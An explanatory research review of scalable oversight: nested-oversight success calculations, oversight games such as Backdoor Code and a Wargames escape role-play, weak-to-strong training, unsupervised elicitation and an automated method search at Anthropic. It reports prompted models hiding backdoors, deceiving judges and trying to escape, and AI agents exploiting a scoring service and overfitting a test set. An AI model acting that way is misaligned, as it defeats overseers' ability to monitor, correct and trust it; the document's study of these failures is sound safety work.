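Below g₁, the player is not capable enough to play at all, like a toddler at chess. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general capability adds m points of skill at the game. Above g₂, more capability doesn't help, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

Engels and colleagues checked this shape on a counting game. Two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can't lose, so a model that finds this rule can't improve any further. The language models wrote programs to play the game, and the models' ratings showed both plateaus with a rise in between, although some of the weaker models didn't fit the curve. In the oversight games, the researchers included a plateau only where the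 data justified the extra parameters.

### Dividing the gap into steps

A weak overseer will usually lose to a much stronger system. In nested oversight, the weak overseer instead oversees a system only slightly stronger than itself. If that succeeds, the newly trusted system oversees a stronger one, and so on up to the target. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but reaching the target takes more of them, and every one has to succeed.

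Let g now stand for the general gap, the difference in general rating between the first overseer and the target system, and let d be the domain gap, the target's rating as adversary minus the first overseer's rating as overseer. The slopes of the two fitted lines are m_G for overseers and m_H for adversaries. If n equal steps cover the general gap and the first overseer's domain rating is set to zero, the ratings in step j are

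overseer: (j − 1) × m_G × g/n

adversary: d − m_H × g + j × m_H × g/n

The Elo formula turns each pair of ratings into a win probability, and multiplying the n probabilities gives the chance that the whole chain succeeds. When both slopes are 1, the adversary leads by the same d − g + g/n points in every step, so

success = [1 + 10^((d − g + g/n)/400)]^(−n).

One of the paper's examples has a general gap of 500 and a domain gap of 300. The table shows the calculation for this example and for the same case with a domain gap of 100. A negative lead means the overseer is ahead.

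| Steps | Adversary's lead per step (d = 300) | Success | Adversary's lead per step (d = 100) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 100 | 36.0% |
| 2 | 50 | 18.4% | −150 | 49.5% |
| 3 | −33 | 16.4% | −233 | 49.9% |
| 4 | −75 | 13.5% | −275 | 47.4% |

With a domain gap of 300, two steps are best. The second step cuts the adversary's lead from 300 points to 50, which raises the chance of winning each step from 15.1% to 42.9%. The chance of winning both is 42.9% squared, or 18.4%. A third step raises the chance per step to 54.8%, but the chance of winning all three is 16.4%. With a domain gap of 100, three steps narrowly beat two.

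More steps can help only if an overseer tends to beat an adversary of its own general capability. With both slopes at 1, d must therefore be smaller than g. Otherwise the overseer is behind in every step, however short, and Engels and colleagues show that a single step is then best. When the overseer is far ahead, the best number of steps approaches g × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points of general gap. For a gap of 1,500 points, the best number would be about nine.

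### How much a fitting error matters

With a general gap of 500 and slopes of 1, three steps are best for domain gaps up to about 138, two for gaps from there to about 388, and one for larger gaps. A team that estimated the domain gap at 300 would choose two steps, but one would be better if the true gap was 390. An error in a slope can also lead to the wrong choice. If the overseers' slope is really 0.75, one step succeeds 15.1% of the time and two steps 14.7%.

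Near these boundaries a wrong choice matters little, since the two options are almost equally good. Larger errors matter more. Suppose a team estimates the domain gap at 100 when it is really 400. It chooses three steps, which succeed 6.7% of the time, while a single step would have succeeded 9.1% of the time. The team also expected to succeed 49.9% of the time. That overestimate is far more dangerous than the choice of three steps, because the team might go ahead with a system that it would otherwise have left alone. Engels and colleagues hope that the same calculation, run on more realistic games, will estimate the probability that a powerful AI system escapes human control, which requires the success rate itself to be accurate.

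### Four oversight games

They applied the recipe to four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify and vote out one hidden killer, who eliminates a villager each night. In their version of debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the adversaries. In Backdoor Code, the adversary alters a program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong output on one chosen input, and the overseer has to flag it. Wargames is a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape from a company over five simulated months while a monitor tries to contain it.

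| Game | Overseers' ratings as capability rises | Adversaries' ratings as capability rises | Success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rise faster than the adversaries' | Rise | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rise | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Almost flat, from a higher start | Rise steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rise | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The success rates assume the best number of steps for each game, and they fall further as the gap widens.

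Debate's score of 51.7% is barely better than guessing, because its judge only has to choose between two answers and would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin. This makes its lead over the other protocols look larger than it is. The line for debaters is nearly flat, meaning that a stronger debater is hardly any harder to judge than a weaker one. That keeps the score from falling much lower, but it also means that extra steps help little. If the line were exactly flat, the first short step would be as hard as crossing the whole gap at once, and every further step would only add another chance to fail.

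In Mafia, villagers who drew lots each day to decide whom to vote out would catch the killer in about 38% of games that open with a day and 47% of those that open with a night. Villagers with a predicted success rate of 13.5% would therefore do better to ignore the discussion and draw lots. The Elo formula does not treat the success rate from guessing as a minimum, so its predictions can fall towards zero.

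A team also can't use these four percentages to choose between protocols, because the task and the meaning of failure differ between games. To compare debate with a single auditor, for example, it would need to run both on the same questions. Even within debate, the fitted lines depended on the questions. The judges' ratings rose with capability on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and a set of logic problems, but were mostly flat on BoolQ (yes/no questions). The debate may not have caused these rises, because a stronger judge can also answer more of the questions unaided.

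### Why the best number of steps can rise and then fall

In Backdoor Code, the best number of steps rises from one to two and then returns to one as the general gap grows. Engels and colleagues suggest that this happens because the adversaries start with lower ratings than the overseers but improve faster. In an invented example of this pattern, an adversary as capable as the first overseer is rated 600 points below it, and the slope is 1 for adversaries and 0.25 for overseers.

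| General gap | Success with one step | Success with two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 76.0% | 73.5% |
| 600 | 50.0% | 51.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| 1,400 | 0.99% | 0.96% |

At a gap of 400, the first overseer is still well ahead of the target, and a second step only adds risk. At 600, the first overseer is level with the target, and an intermediate system is a slightly better overseer for the final step. At 1,400, the adversaries are so much stronger that the intermediate system is hardly a better overseer than the first, and oversight must also succeed at the step that produces the intermediate system. A team that tuned at a gap of 600 or 1,000 and kept two steps at 1,400 would have made the wrong choice, although no choice would offer much protection at that gap.

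The line for adversaries in this game may not stay steep. More capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, meaning the program still passed its tests but gave the wrong output on the chosen input. Their backdoors were no harder to spot. Once nearly all of a model's backdoors work, the line should level off. The best number of steps could then fall back to one later than predicted, or not at all.

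### Extending the lines beyond the data

The models in these experiments had general ratings from 1103, for a small Llama model, to 1377, for a version of GPT-4o. Even a 400-point gap is wider than this 274-point range, and the calculation assumes that no curve levels off along the way. In the Backdoor Code games that Engels and colleagues ran, the strongest adversaries did not win much more than half the time against the weakest overseers, so the predicted success rate of 10% at a gap of 400 depends on a part of the line that they did not observe. A straight line can also miss a change of direction, as it would have in the image game, where the judge's accuracy rose for most of the range and then fell.

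Other attempts to predict performance on specific tasks give little reason for confidence. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reanalysed existing data on how models' task performance changes as their pretraining loss (their error at predicting text) falls. Only 39% of cases followed a predictable trend, and apparently harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. The horizontal axis was pretraining loss rather than a chatbot rating, but both methods fit a simple curve and extend it.

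The direction of a trend can also depend on the game. In Mafia, overseers gained more from general capability than adversaries did. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied Among Us, another game of hidden roles, and their post about the work suggests that the leading models win more because they are better at deceiving, not at detecting deception. A team would therefore expect its overseers to catch up as models improve if it tuned on Mafia, but to fall behind if it tuned on Among Us.

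*FormalJudge* (2026) also provides a counterexample to the flat lines for adversaries in debate and Wargames. It tested four sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, both as agents that deceive and as judges that look for deception. This gave 16 pairings, with 200 deceptive and 200 honest records of each agent's work. Every method that relied on a language model's verdict became less accurate as the agents grew larger, because larger agents produced more convincing fake files and more coherent false reasoning. The study's own method, which uses formal verification, outperformed the best of these by a wider margin as the agents grew, so a comparison using only the smallest agents would have understated its advantage.

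A team can partly test an extrapolation before relying on it by fitting the lines to weaker models (say, those rated below 1250), predicting the win rates of stronger ones, and comparing the predictions with the actual games. Models released since the study would provide a harder and more informative test. The test would still need games with a known winner. Engels and colleagues determined the winner using hidden tests for the programs, assigned roles in Mafia and answer keys in debate. In Wargames, another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the story and decided whether the AI system had escaped, so the result treated as true was that model's judgment.

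### Are the steps independent?

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that success in one step is independent of success in the next. Engels and colleagues ran only single steps and note that errors could compound or shrink from one step to the next in a real chain.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two overseers that judge the same claim. If they wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

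p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The same formula gives the chance that two oversight steps both succeed, if p₁ and p₂ are their chances of success. Correlation does harm when the second overseer is a backup for the first, because the two miss the same errors, but it helps in a chain where both steps must succeed, because the successes coincide more often. For example, with a general gap of 500 and a domain gap of 400, one step succeeds 9.1% of the time and two independent steps succeed 8.8% of the time, so one is best. If the correlation is 0.3, two steps succeed 15.1% of the time, which makes two the better choice. The best number of steps can therefore depend on the correlation between them, which single-step games don't measure.

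That quantity is also unlikely to stay constant along the chain, since more capable models tend to share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer also share more errors, but it measured models answering the same questions, and successive steps of oversight might behave differently. Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing overseers from different developers changed little. With one of their methods for reading models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

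A more basic problem is that the formula treats a system that loses to its overseer as a trustworthy overseer for the next step, when all the first overseer has done is stop one attempt to get past it. A system caught trying to hide a backdoor may still be misaligned, and it might let the next system's backdoor through. The second step would then be less likely to succeed than the fitted rating implies, and adding steps would do more harm than the calculation shows.

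### The capability measure and the adversaries

Chatbot Arena records which answers people like, so its ratings may reflect a model's fit with human preferences as well as its intelligence, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. Developers can also inflate the ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies tested several versions of a model privately on the site and published only the best result. In its simulations, choosing the best of ten versions raised the score by about 100 points.

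An error of that size can change the choice in the worked example. Suppose the target's general rating is 100 points too high, making the true general gap 400 instead of 500, while the domain gap is still 300 and both slopes are 1. One step then succeeds 15.1% of the time and two steps 13.0%, so the team should use one step instead of the two it had planned. The smaller general gap makes two-step oversight harder because, with the domain gap fixed, it means that adversaries as capable as the first overseer are stronger than the team thought, so the intermediate step is harder to win.

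The adversaries in all four games were ordinary models prompted to deceive. Engels and colleagues could not train them to deceive because many were proprietary, and they warn that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial system could do. In Wargames, models of all strengths tried roughly the same strategies, which may be why the stronger ones did not escape more often. Training might teach a strong model to use abilities that prompting did not bring out, and escape rates would then start to rise with model strength.

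This would affect the best number of steps as well as the success rate. With a general gap of 500, a domain gap of 300 and an overseers' slope of 1, two steps succeed 6.5% of the time if the adversaries' line is flat and 18.4% if its slope is 1. One step succeeds 15.1% of the time with either slope. A team that measured the slope with prompted adversaries could therefore choose one step when two would work better against trained adversaries.

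A rival proposal is to test the protocol at the capability level where it will be used, on outputs the testers already know are bad. This avoids extrapolating across capability levels.

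## Tuning with weak labels, easy labels or no labels

A team can test a protocol on bad outputs only if somebody knows which outputs are bad. At the frontier, the team may have only a weaker supervisor's labels, true labels for easier questions, or no labels at all. Two studies show how much worse tuning works under these conditions. Both studied ways of training a model or extracting its answers, not debates, but tuning a debate involves similar choices, such as which method to use and when to stop training.

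### The price of not knowing when to stop

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model, the supervisor, on the true labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the tasks were chess puzzles, 22 sets of yes/no language questions, and predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer (reward modelling). To score each student, they also trained the same large model on true labels and measured the gap between its performance and the supervisor's. The student's score, called performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of that gap it closes.

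If that gap is 20 points of accuracy, 10 points of PGR equal 2 points of accuracy. If it is 2 points, a one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy moves its PGR by 50 points, so PGR is unreliable when the gap is small. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, but in reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10%.

The stopping point matters because the student learns to predict the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data it would copy the supervisor perfectly, and its PGR would be zero. In practice it does better, because it can predict most of the labels from what it learned about the task in pretraining. The labels it fails to predict are then mostly the supervisor's mistakes, and further training makes it copy them. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often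 rose and then fell before training had covered every example once.

Burns and colleagues compared three points at which to stop training on the language tasks. Stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping when agreement with the weak labels peaked. Stopping by the weak labels therefore achieved only about a third of the possible gain. The researchers call stopping by true labels "cheating", since nobody could do it on a task without known answers. The loss from not knowing the answers is about 10 points, or slightly less, because picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates the peak. In reward modelling, stopping by true labels gained about 5 points over training to the end.

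Weak labels are a poor guide to when to stop training, because a student scored against them is marked wrong wherever it corrects the supervisor. A team that stops when agreement with the weak labels is highest therefore favours a student that copies the supervisor's mistakes. The same scoring error can let a labelling model reverse a ranking in Dorner and colleagues' proof.

A better training method can reduce the disadvantage of tuning with weak labels. Burns and colleagues added a "confidence loss", which trains the student partly on its own current answers. For the largest students, the training target gave the weak label a weight of 0.25 and the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no, a weight of 0.75. If the supervisor puts the probability of "yes" at 30% and the student's rounded answer is yes, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student can keep an answer that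 the supervisor thinks is wrong. With the widest gap between supervisor and student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For large gaps, it also reduced the advantage of using true rather than weak labels to decide when to stop training, from 15 points to about 5.

### Which choices carried over

Burns and colleagues tuned their methods' settings only on smaller models and eight of the 22 language datasets, then ran the methods on the full GPT-4 and the remaining datasets. The confidence loss produced a large gain there too, so the settings carried over to a stronger model and to new questions of a similar kind. But the tuning used true labels, and the researchers checked their student models against the correct answers many times while developing the methods. This practice becomes riskier as a team tries more methods, as Anthropic's automated researchers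 did in a later search.

The choice of method carried over less well. With smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training, so a team that compared the two only at a small gap would have rejected the method that worked best at a large one. The best method also differed between the three kinds of task. On chess puzzles, it was training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one before and trained on its labels. The chain brought only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modelling. For reward modelling, the best method was to train the student first on the text of the conversations, without ratings, which raised PGR by 10 to 20 points.

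The confidence loss is also suited to data with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, because it rounds the student's answers so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". The researchers had balanced their datasets, which required the true labels. In preliminary work, confidence losses gave poor results on very unbalanced data. An overseer looking for one malicious program among a hundred safe ones would have to estimate the share of malicious programs from the weak labels.

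Both studies' results could also be too optimistic because a future system may copy a human supervisor's errors sooner in training, leaving less time to stop. Burns and colleagues raise this concern about their own results. Their students had not learned to imitate small language models in pretraining, but a future system trained on human text will be very good at predicting what people would say.

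### Later work on stopping

Whether stopping early helps at all can depend on the amount of data. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied small image-style networks in which the supervisor can learn only easy features of the data and the student can also learn hard ones. Some examples have both, so the supervisor labels them correctly by the easy feature, and the student learns the hard feature from them. In one simulation, the supervisor was right 85.1% of the time:

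| Examples for the student | What happened as training continued |
|---|---|
| 75 | The student fitted every label but stayed close to the supervisor's accuracy |
| 2,000 | It ended above the supervisor, with no need to stop early |
| 20,000 | It became almost perfect early on, then got worse |

Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, there is a stopping point at which the student gives the true answer even on the examples that the supervisor mislabelled. In their experiments, long training then brought the student's performance back down to about the supervisor's level or below, though they did not prove this. A team that tuned its training on 2,000 examples would have concluded that it should train to the end, which is the wrong rule for 20,000.

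*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for another simplified model that the student improves at first and then reaches a limit set by the supervisor's bias. Neither theory provides a way to find, without true labels, the best point to stop training a real language model.

Models that train on their own answers have a similar problem. In one common method, a model answers each question many times and earns a reward for agreeing with its most frequent answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that this initially improved mathematical reasoning about as fast as training on the correct answers. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) recounts that performance collapsed in longer runs, and that keeping only questions with consistent answers delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. *Can Large Reasoning Models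 Self-Train?* suggests using a small set of questions with known correct answers to decide when to stop training.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how such a collapse can happen. If the most frequent answer is wrong, rewarding it makes it even more frequent, while correct answers get no reward. The share of questions where the most frequent answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty, so the danger is greatest on the questions closest to the frontier.

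*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain why majority votes can train a model nearly as well as verified answers, even when many of the votes are wrong. It examines whether the errors across a whole batch of questions have a component in common, because a shared error pushes the model the same way every time, while scattered errors can cancel out. According to the paper, it is still unsettled when training without labels works. *Trust Functions* (2026) filters the weak labels instead of stopping training early, using small networks trained on a model's internal activations to decide which labels to use.

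### Why more unlabelled data does not help

A team with several weak supervisors must also choose whose labels to use. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that even unlimited unlabelled data may not settle this. In their example, every input contains three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. Supervisor 1 answers 2u + z + v and supervisor 2 answers −2u + z − v. The student can learn from u and z but cannot represent v. The truth is either ½u + v or its exact opposite. The mean squared errors, worked out from these formulas, are:

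| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

If the first column is right, the team should rely more on supervisor 1, and training a student on that supervisor's labels alone makes the answers worse. If the second column is right, the team should rely more on supervisor 2, and training a student on supervisor 1's labels alone makes the answers better. The inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are the same in both cases, so the team can't determine which column is right by any analysis of them. The same problem arises in choosing between two protocols whose verdicts are disputed.

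Fairly few true labels are enough to resolve it. When a team uses n true labels to weight m supervisors, the expected loss from imperfect weights is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n, however large the student is. These results cover squared error and linear learners, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data. But a method that claims to choose well on every task without labels would have to account for this example.

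### Extracting answers with easy labels or none

The second study tests methods that don't use a supervisor's labels. They assume that a pretrained model already represents whether a statement is true, and try to find that representation.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) use internal coherence maximization (ICM) to search for a consistent set of labels. A set scores high when the model can predict each label from the rest and few labels contradict one another. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one at a time. For each new example, the model predicts the label from all the others. The algorithm then repairs contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum both marked true, and keeps the change if the total score rises. Early in the search, it sometimes accepts a lower score to avoid getting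 stuck.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) reads the model's internal activations instead. It presents each claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and looks for a direction in the activations along which the two versions get confident, opposite scores. A probe is a tool that scores activations along such a direction.

| Accuracy after training on | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Preferred answers (Alpaca) |
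|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| ICM labels | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| CCS probe, no labels | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |

The reference labels are true answers in the first two columns and one person's preferences in the third. ICM nearly matches true labels on these tasks, but Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make it fail. For each pair of poems, they counted the one that mentioned the sun as better, but they asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model has no reason to connect a poem's quality with the sun.

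Easy-to-hard training uses true labels, but only for questions that people can answer. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that large models trained on easy examples often did well overall. In chess, training on easy puzzles raised the average score across all puzzles, but scores on the hardest ones stayed about the same or fell slightly. A team that looked only at the average would have missed this result on the puzzles closest to a frontier task.

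Easy labels are probably also a weak guide to when to stop training. A supervisor makes few mistakes on easy questions, so a student could copy all of the supervisor's errors on hard questions without losing much accuracy on the easy set.

### Three stress tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks make these methods look too good. On such benchmarks, truth is the most prominent feature, right and wrong answers are equally common, and every question has an answer. They removed these advantages one at a time and tested CCS, related probes, a probe trained on simple comparisons of numbers (the easy task), and several ways of prompting Llama 3.1 models. In place of ICM they used bootstrapped prompting, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its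 own previous labels. This method needs less compute, and earlier work had found it about as accurate.

In the first test, the model had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. The researchers gave one solution, chosen at random, a feature unrelated to correctness. When the feature was a statement in the prompt that a professor agreed with that solution's answer, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when the feature was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense.

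They also used political statements with two sets of labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. Every method followed leaning when the question was about leaning. When the question was about correctness, every method except combinations of many probes still followed leaning more closely. An invented example shows how ICM could make this mistake. Suppose a model can predict each of 100 labels from the others with 90% confidence if the labels follow political leaning, and with 70% confidence if they follow truth. The sums of log probabilities are 100 × ln 0.9 = −10.5 and 100 × ln 0.7 = −35.7. If neither set contradicts itself, ICM scores the leaning labels higher.

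The second test varied the balance of the training data. One task was to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen safe sequence ranks above a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, the number-comparison probe scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, and no other method exceeded 0.75. The probe doesn't use those sequences, so their balance could not affect its score. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 on balanced data. A team that tuned on the small model with balanced data would therefore have picked CCS, even though the number-comparison probe was the best method for the larger model and more realistic, unbalanced data.

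On mathematics problems, imbalance clearly hurt CCS when every training solution was right, but CCS worked as well or better when every solution was wrong. Canavan and colleagues had expected both kinds of imbalance to cause trouble, so a team could not easily have predicted which one would.

The third test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give confident scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions. The researchers measured this by the share of the total variation in scores that came from the solutions. For example, if the two groups have the same average score, but the variance is 4 for the solutions and 1 for the opinions, the share is 80%. If the model is equally confident about both groups, the share is 50%. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but no method that worked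 without labels for the task reached a share of 60%.

Two remedies helped on some tests, but neither was reliable across them. One combined 128 or 256 probes in the hope that some would track truth. The other added true labels from the easy task, either to train a CCS probe or to decide how much weight to give each of many probes. Combining probes worked on the political statements, where single probes had failed. The experiments did not cover weak-to-strong training or models that deliberately interfere, and the models had to answer without reasoning in writing, so stronger models might do better.

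### The true labels still in the experiment

Even the methods without labels relied partly on true labels. A language model has many layers, and the quality of a probe depends on which one it reads. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS did best on the original mathematics problems, and they needed the answer key to identify it. They kept the same layer for the modified datasets, so this choice at least had to work on datasets that weren't used to make it.

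A probe also doesn't show which end of its direction means "true". For the probes trained without labels, the researchers picked the end that gave the higher AUROC against the true labels. Picking the wrong end turns a probe that is right 70% of the time into one that is right 30% of the time. Nine true labels would be enough to pick the better end of such a probe about 90% of the time. With no true labels, the team has to guess or use the end that worked on an easier task, where the direction might have a different meaning. Wen and colleagues gave CCS even more help in their comparison by choosing both the layer and the end by accuracy on each benchmark. ICM doesn't need this help, and they adjusted its main setting based only on how fast the search ran.

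### Choosing a protocol by consistency

The stress tests suggest that if a team without answers chose the oversight protocol with the most consistent verdicts, between runs or between judges, it would reward whatever feature the judges notice most. Suppose the judge in one protocol always sides with the answer a professor supports, and professors in these questions are right half the time. Its verdicts are identical on every run and 50% accurate. In a second protocol, the judge is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent between runs. Two runs then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of yes/no questions, so the team would choose the first protocol.

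*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes a serious argument for coherence. It relates debate, bootstrapping and ICM to a common principle, that a model should prefer the set of answers that is most probable as a whole. It argues that a pretrained model provides the best starting assumptions available because it has learned from the largest available sample of data. The argument is strongest when the concept the overseer wants is also the one most natural to the model, and weaker when the two differ, as with the poems and the political statements.

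Consistency is still useful for rejecting protocols. If two runs give opposite verdicts on 32% of yes/no questions, one of them is wrong on each of those questions, so their average error rate must be at least 16%. A team that can tolerate only 5% errors can reject that protocol without any true labels.

Canavan and colleagues warn that a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice could fail without any sign until the damage was done. They recommend evaluating methods on datasets that include the difficulties expected in use. For a debate protocol, a proxy task could consist mostly of harmless cases, with some questions that have no answer and a respected source that supports the wrong answer half the time. The team would still need an answer key for the proxy and could include only the misleading features it had thought of.

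## Automated search for a supervision method, and what carried over

A team that has an answer key can leave the search for a method to AI agents, which can write, run and score hundreds of experiments. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes such a search at Anthropic, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The researchers then tried some of the resulting methods on new tasks and on a production model.

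### Nine agents and a scoring service

The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without true labels, but could read the other agents' findings and code. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a separate service, which held the labels and returned the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on true labels that the idea closed.

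Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. The search cost about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.93, starts from a CCS probe. It labels one end of the probe's direction "true", choosing the end that agrees with the supervisor on most examples. It gives more weight to examples where the probe and the supervisor agree, then adjusts the student to give confident answers that stay the same when the two chatbot answers swap places.

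No step of this method uses a true label, but the agents knew that it worked here only because the service scored the result.

### From chat to mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to two new tasks, judging solutions to mathematics problems and judging computer programs. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. A team that had tested it only on mathematics could reasonably have expected it to help on code too.

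Wen and colleagues explain that the second-best method relies heavily on the strong model's answers before training, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. They don't explain why the best method's PGR was only half as high on code. They conclude that, in general, whether a method carries over depends on which of the model's abilities it exploits.

These scores measure how well the methods carried over, but not how well their settings did, because the researchers kept each method's components and allowed new hyperparameters (numerical settings such as the learning rate) for each dataset. Choosing hyperparameters by PGR requires true labels for the new task. Without those labels, a team working on a frontier task would have to keep the settings from the chat data, and nobody reported how the methods performed with those settings.

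The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but the technical post gives it a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tried on Sonnet 4.

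The method tried on Sonnet 4 corrects the supervisor's labels using Bayes' rule. It asks the untrained strong model which answer is better, using several prompts and both orders, and estimates how often the supervisor errs on each kind of example. Suppose the supervisor prefers answer A and is right 70% of the time on such examples. If the strong model gives A only a 10% chance of being better, the combined probability is

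0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 21%,

so the method reverses the label. If the strong model gives A a 45% chance, the result is 66% and the label stays.

On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to usefully correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because they had the model choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first. A team could have foreseen this failure by measuring the strength of the preferences, which doesn't require true labels. But that check would not reveal a model that is confidently wrong.

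### How picking the winner inflates its score

A winning method can also do worse on new data because luck helped it win, as in the example of ten sandwiching protocols. This effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose twenty methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a team scores each on a separate set of 200 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points. The highest of the twenty scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above 70%, so the winner looks about six points better than it is. The table shows how the winner's average score depends on the number of methods and items.

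| Equally good methods tried | Winner's score on 200 items | Winner's score on 800 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 20 | 76% | 73% |
| 200 | 79% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 75% |

If the supervisor scores 60%, a student trained on true labels scores 80%, and every method has a true score of 70%, then every method's true performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.50. When tested on 200 items, the best of twenty such methods would seem to have a PGR of 0.80, and the best of a thousand would seem to have closed the whole gap.

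The inflation is smaller when all the methods are tested on the same items, as they usually are. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) points out that an easy set of items raises every method's score, which doesn't help any one method win. If the scores have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation for twenty methods on 200 items falls from six points to three.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the held-out test set had in effect become a validation set, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, which control the chance elements of training. It kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Trying more seeds produces more candidates to choose from but no new ideas. A lucky seed may produce a model that really is better, but a team applying the method to another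 task must draw a new seed.

Limiting submissions suppressed this behaviour only when agents were allowed about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of search. With looser limits, they rationed their submissions and continued. They also exploited weaknesses in the scoring set-up, and Anthropic disqualified the entries where it detected this. Luck and exploitation are unlikely to explain most of the 0.97, since the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics, but nobody has measured how much they contributed.

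In other automated searches, gains have often held up. *Scientist World* (2026) compared the scores that agents optimised with scores on data they never saw. Gains reversed on the unseen data in 8% of runs that improved an existing method and 5% of runs that designed a new one. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) suggests this is because the surviving strategy is often a short list of familiar choices, too short to record the quirks of a particular test set. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, that score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

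Luck can inflate a program's score even when the program is a good choice. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied searches that repeatedly revise a program and return a high-scoring version. On one task, the returned program's score was 12.7 points too high with 64 validation items and 5.2 points too high with 256. But the program chosen with 64 items improved at least as much on new data as the one chosen with 256.

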